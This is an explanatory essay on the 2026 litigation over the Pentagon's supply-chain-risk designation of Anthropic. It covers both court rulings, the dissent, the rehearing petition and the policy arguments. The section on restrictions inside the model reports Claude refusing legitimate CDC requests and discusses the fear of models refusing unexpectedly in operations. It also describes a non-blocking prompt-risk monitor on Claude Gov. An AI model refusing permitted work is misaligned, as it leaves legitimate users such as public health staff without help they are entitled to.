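American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the military became looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they always included the two prohibitions. The Pentagon nevertheless gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

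That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

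Anthropic prohibited autonomous attacks because it thought Claude could not yet be trusted to find a target, decide to attack it and fire without a person involved. It defended the surveillance prohibition by arguing that AI allowed surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it accepted the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to accept the clause.

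The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of the legal powers Hegseth relied on.

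### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. One, section 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems through a globalised technology industry. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under this Act. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and filed both on 9 March.

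| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The section 3252 designation, Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Why it thought the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
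| Whether notice had to come first | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September |

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin had temporarily blocked the measures in March. In August she ruled without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. Her decision struck down the section 3252 designation and blocked both wider bans, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

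Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The Pentagon's entire justification for the designation was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations. Michael wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

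The government's other actions also made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. On 24 February, Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national defence. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited.

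The government has more freedom to restrict the speech of its contractors than that of the general public. Lin decided that this looser standard did not apply, because the measures went far beyond ending a contract. They covered agencies with no role in national security and private deals unrelated to the military. She would have ruled the same way even if the looser standard had applied.

Section 3252 did not authorise measures that broad either. In court, government lawyers retreated from Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that they said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

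Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Michael warned in his memo that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to do this, and by August the government no longer disputed this.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

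The case depended heavily on the word "manipulate". Katsas accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once blocked requests from government users.

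The court also relied on a dispute over a military operation abroad. According to media reports in the case record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Lin noted in the order that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Lin also noted that nobody had identified any attempt to stop it. The majority thought the dispute had still left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

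The 2018 Act allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic could argue that the Pentagon should have removed Claude only from the systems where a refusal would be dangerous. The majority said Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than spend time and money examining every contractor's use of Claude. This reading makes the requirement rather weak, since an agency can nearly always save time by excluding a supplier completely.

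The judges also decided that urgency allowed the Pentagon to give notice afterwards. The Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, and Hegseth rejected Anthropic's response on 3 June.

On free speech, the majority pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding. According to the court's timeline, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only after Anthropic refused the clause.

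Lin had used the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. The two prohibitions had been in Anthropic's terms for two years without causing trouble, so she thought the change was the public argument. The timing can't settle this, because Anthropic refused the clause and criticised the demand in the same statement. Hegseth's threat on 24 February supports the majority, since he made it conditional on the contract term, but Michael's memo lists the company's conduct in the press as part of the risk, which supports Lin. The Pentagon may well have had both motives.

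The two results are compatible even though the courts disagree about motive. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. Lin had also reviewed much broader measures, including a ban on private business that the appeals court did not have to uphold.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the 2018 Act did not apply because it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Act lists manipulation alongside sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she read "manipulate" as requiring deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct. She did not rule on the First Amendment claim.

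Henderson also said that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology industry association, likewise warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

Her reading fits the wording better. If any change that stops a product from doing something counts as manipulation, the Act could cover a company that sells the Pentagon a drone with a height limit. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described different threats. The majority could reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have repeated "an adversary" from the older law. But "any person" concerns who creates the risk and does little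 to define what they must do.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. Anthropic says in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

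The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion stays in force unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

### When a restriction is inside the model

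In April the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. The answer depends on the kind of restriction.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two disputed prohibitions. The Pentagon or its contractors ran Claude on systems where Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If a military unit had used Claude for an autonomous weapon in breach of the contract, Anthropic might never have known.

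Training is different because its effects come with the model. A model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them even on a military server with no connection to its developer, so control at the source can still affect the customer's operations.

Lin's order describes one such case. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, so restrictions meant for the public stopped legitimate work, as with the biologists who tried to use Fable 5. Nobody at Anthropic had decided to obstruct the CDC, and the company worked with the government to fix the problem.

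This is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail soldiers, but the general worry is reasonable. A refusal that delays a public health official by an afternoon could get people killed in combat. The majority wrote about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

Anthropic answered that a delivered model does not change, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The court replied that the military can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The military will want newer versions, and Anthropic shapes each of them through training. Testing would catch a model that often refused military requests, but it could miss one that refused only in rare circumstances.

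But this argument applies to every supplier. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and none can predict every refusal. Anthropic differed because it had openly rejected a contract term, which the Pentagon could take as a sign that the company might later train its objections into a model. But when a supplier states its limits openly, customers can plan around them, which they can't do with limits they don't know about.

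An "any lawful use" clause would not solve the technical problem either. A Pentagon employee might ask a model to find exploitable flaws in hospital software. This is lawful if the hospital belongs to the military and has approved a security test, and generally unlawful if the aim is to shut down a civilian hospital in a war. The clause permits only the first use, but the model may refuse both or help with both.

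A presidential memo in June dealt more directly with the fear that a supplier might interfere. It required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Combined with testing, a rule like this looks like the kind of less intrusive measure favored under the 2018 Act. It would not remove refusals already in the model, but the Pentagon could look for those before accepting delivery.

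### The case for letting officials decide

The government's main argument is about democracy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can defund a war, but neither chose Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with accountable officials. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the President and the Secretary must balance the risks, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

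Michael gave the example of a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander can't reasonably wait for a company's answer during an attack. The arrangement would also have let Anthropic's staff make decisions for which they had neither the military intelligence nor the legal responsibility.

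A supplier that limits the uses of its own product does not stop the government from turning to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. A company would have something closer to a veto only if its model were far better than the alternatives, or if replacing it took too long in an emergency. The Pentagon could reduce both risks by keeping several suppliers.

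### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Companies normally decide what they sell and on what terms. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. If Anthropic believed Claude could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, it had good reason not to sell the model for choosing targets without human supervision.

The two courts disagreed about what the government could do to a company that refused the clause, besides no longer buying from it. Neither court said that Anthropic had to accept the clause or that the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude.

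A government that can impose losses much larger than the contract itself has a strong influence over the terms, even when the law lets a supplier say no. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. The company itself estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, since defence contractors and other agencies would have to drop it too. Lin blocked most of the measures, but a developer willing to give up a $200 million contract for its principles might decide that it could not afford to lose billions.

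The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower than Hegseth's original ban, but besides ending a contract, it stops other companies from using Anthropic as a subcontractor in their work for the Pentagon. Soon after the designation, Lawfare accepted that some concerns about Claude's reliability were real but argued that Hegseth had exceeded his legal powers.

### When the law is behind the technology

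Permitting "any lawful use" protects the public only as well as the law does. Suppose officials may lawfully read any one person's public posts and watch street-camera footage of a public square. With human staff, they could monitor a few thousand people this way. An AI system might monitor everyone in the country and combine the results into a record of each person's friends, movements and opinions. Every step could be lawful under rules whose writers assumed nobody would have enough staff to monitor everyone.

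The government can reply that legislators should fix outdated laws. A company's contract is a poor substitute because it covers only that company's products and the company can change its mind, as OpenAI and Google had already done about military work. But Congress can take years to act, and a supplier's refusal can at least make a practice slower or more expensive in the meantime.

The choice of clause also affects who interprets the limits. Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon's lawyers would normally decide first whether something was lawful, and much of the work would be classified. Anthropic could not have monitored its two prohibitions either, so both versions depend largely on the Pentagon's good faith. But a specific ban leaves officials less to interpret, and an employee who objects can point to it. "Mass surveillance" is still vague enough that the two sides could disagree about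 what it covers.

### What other suppliers accepted

Other leading developers accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms, which Anthropic refused, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of misleading the public. His company had just lost business to OpenAI, so his judgement needs independent support.

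The two approaches have different weaknesses. Anthropic's contract banned specific uses but gave the company no way to detect them. A safety layer might block some requests even if the contract allowed every lawful use. But blocking them would raise the same problem of unexpected refusals that the D.C. Circuit held against Claude. Under the majority's reading of "manipulate", a supplier that accepted the Pentagon's clause could still fall within the 2018 Act because of how its model behaved.

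Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacity. Their employers had a commercial reason to stay out of the dispute, because any supplier that insisted on Anthropic's two prohibitions could lose its military business to one that did not. The Pentagon would face more resistance if all the leading developers insisted on the same limits, but agreeing with each other to do so could raise antitrust problems in the United States.

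The EU's AI Act would not settle such a dispute in Europe, because it does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As Constantin points out, a European developer that objected to a military use would have to rely on its contract.

Congress could settle the question for the United States by passing a law that specifies when a weapon needs a human decision and how far officials may use AI to combine data about Americans. The law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including an open-weight model with no supplier to object. It would also make an "any lawful use" clause less dangerous, because fewer harmful uses would be lawful.
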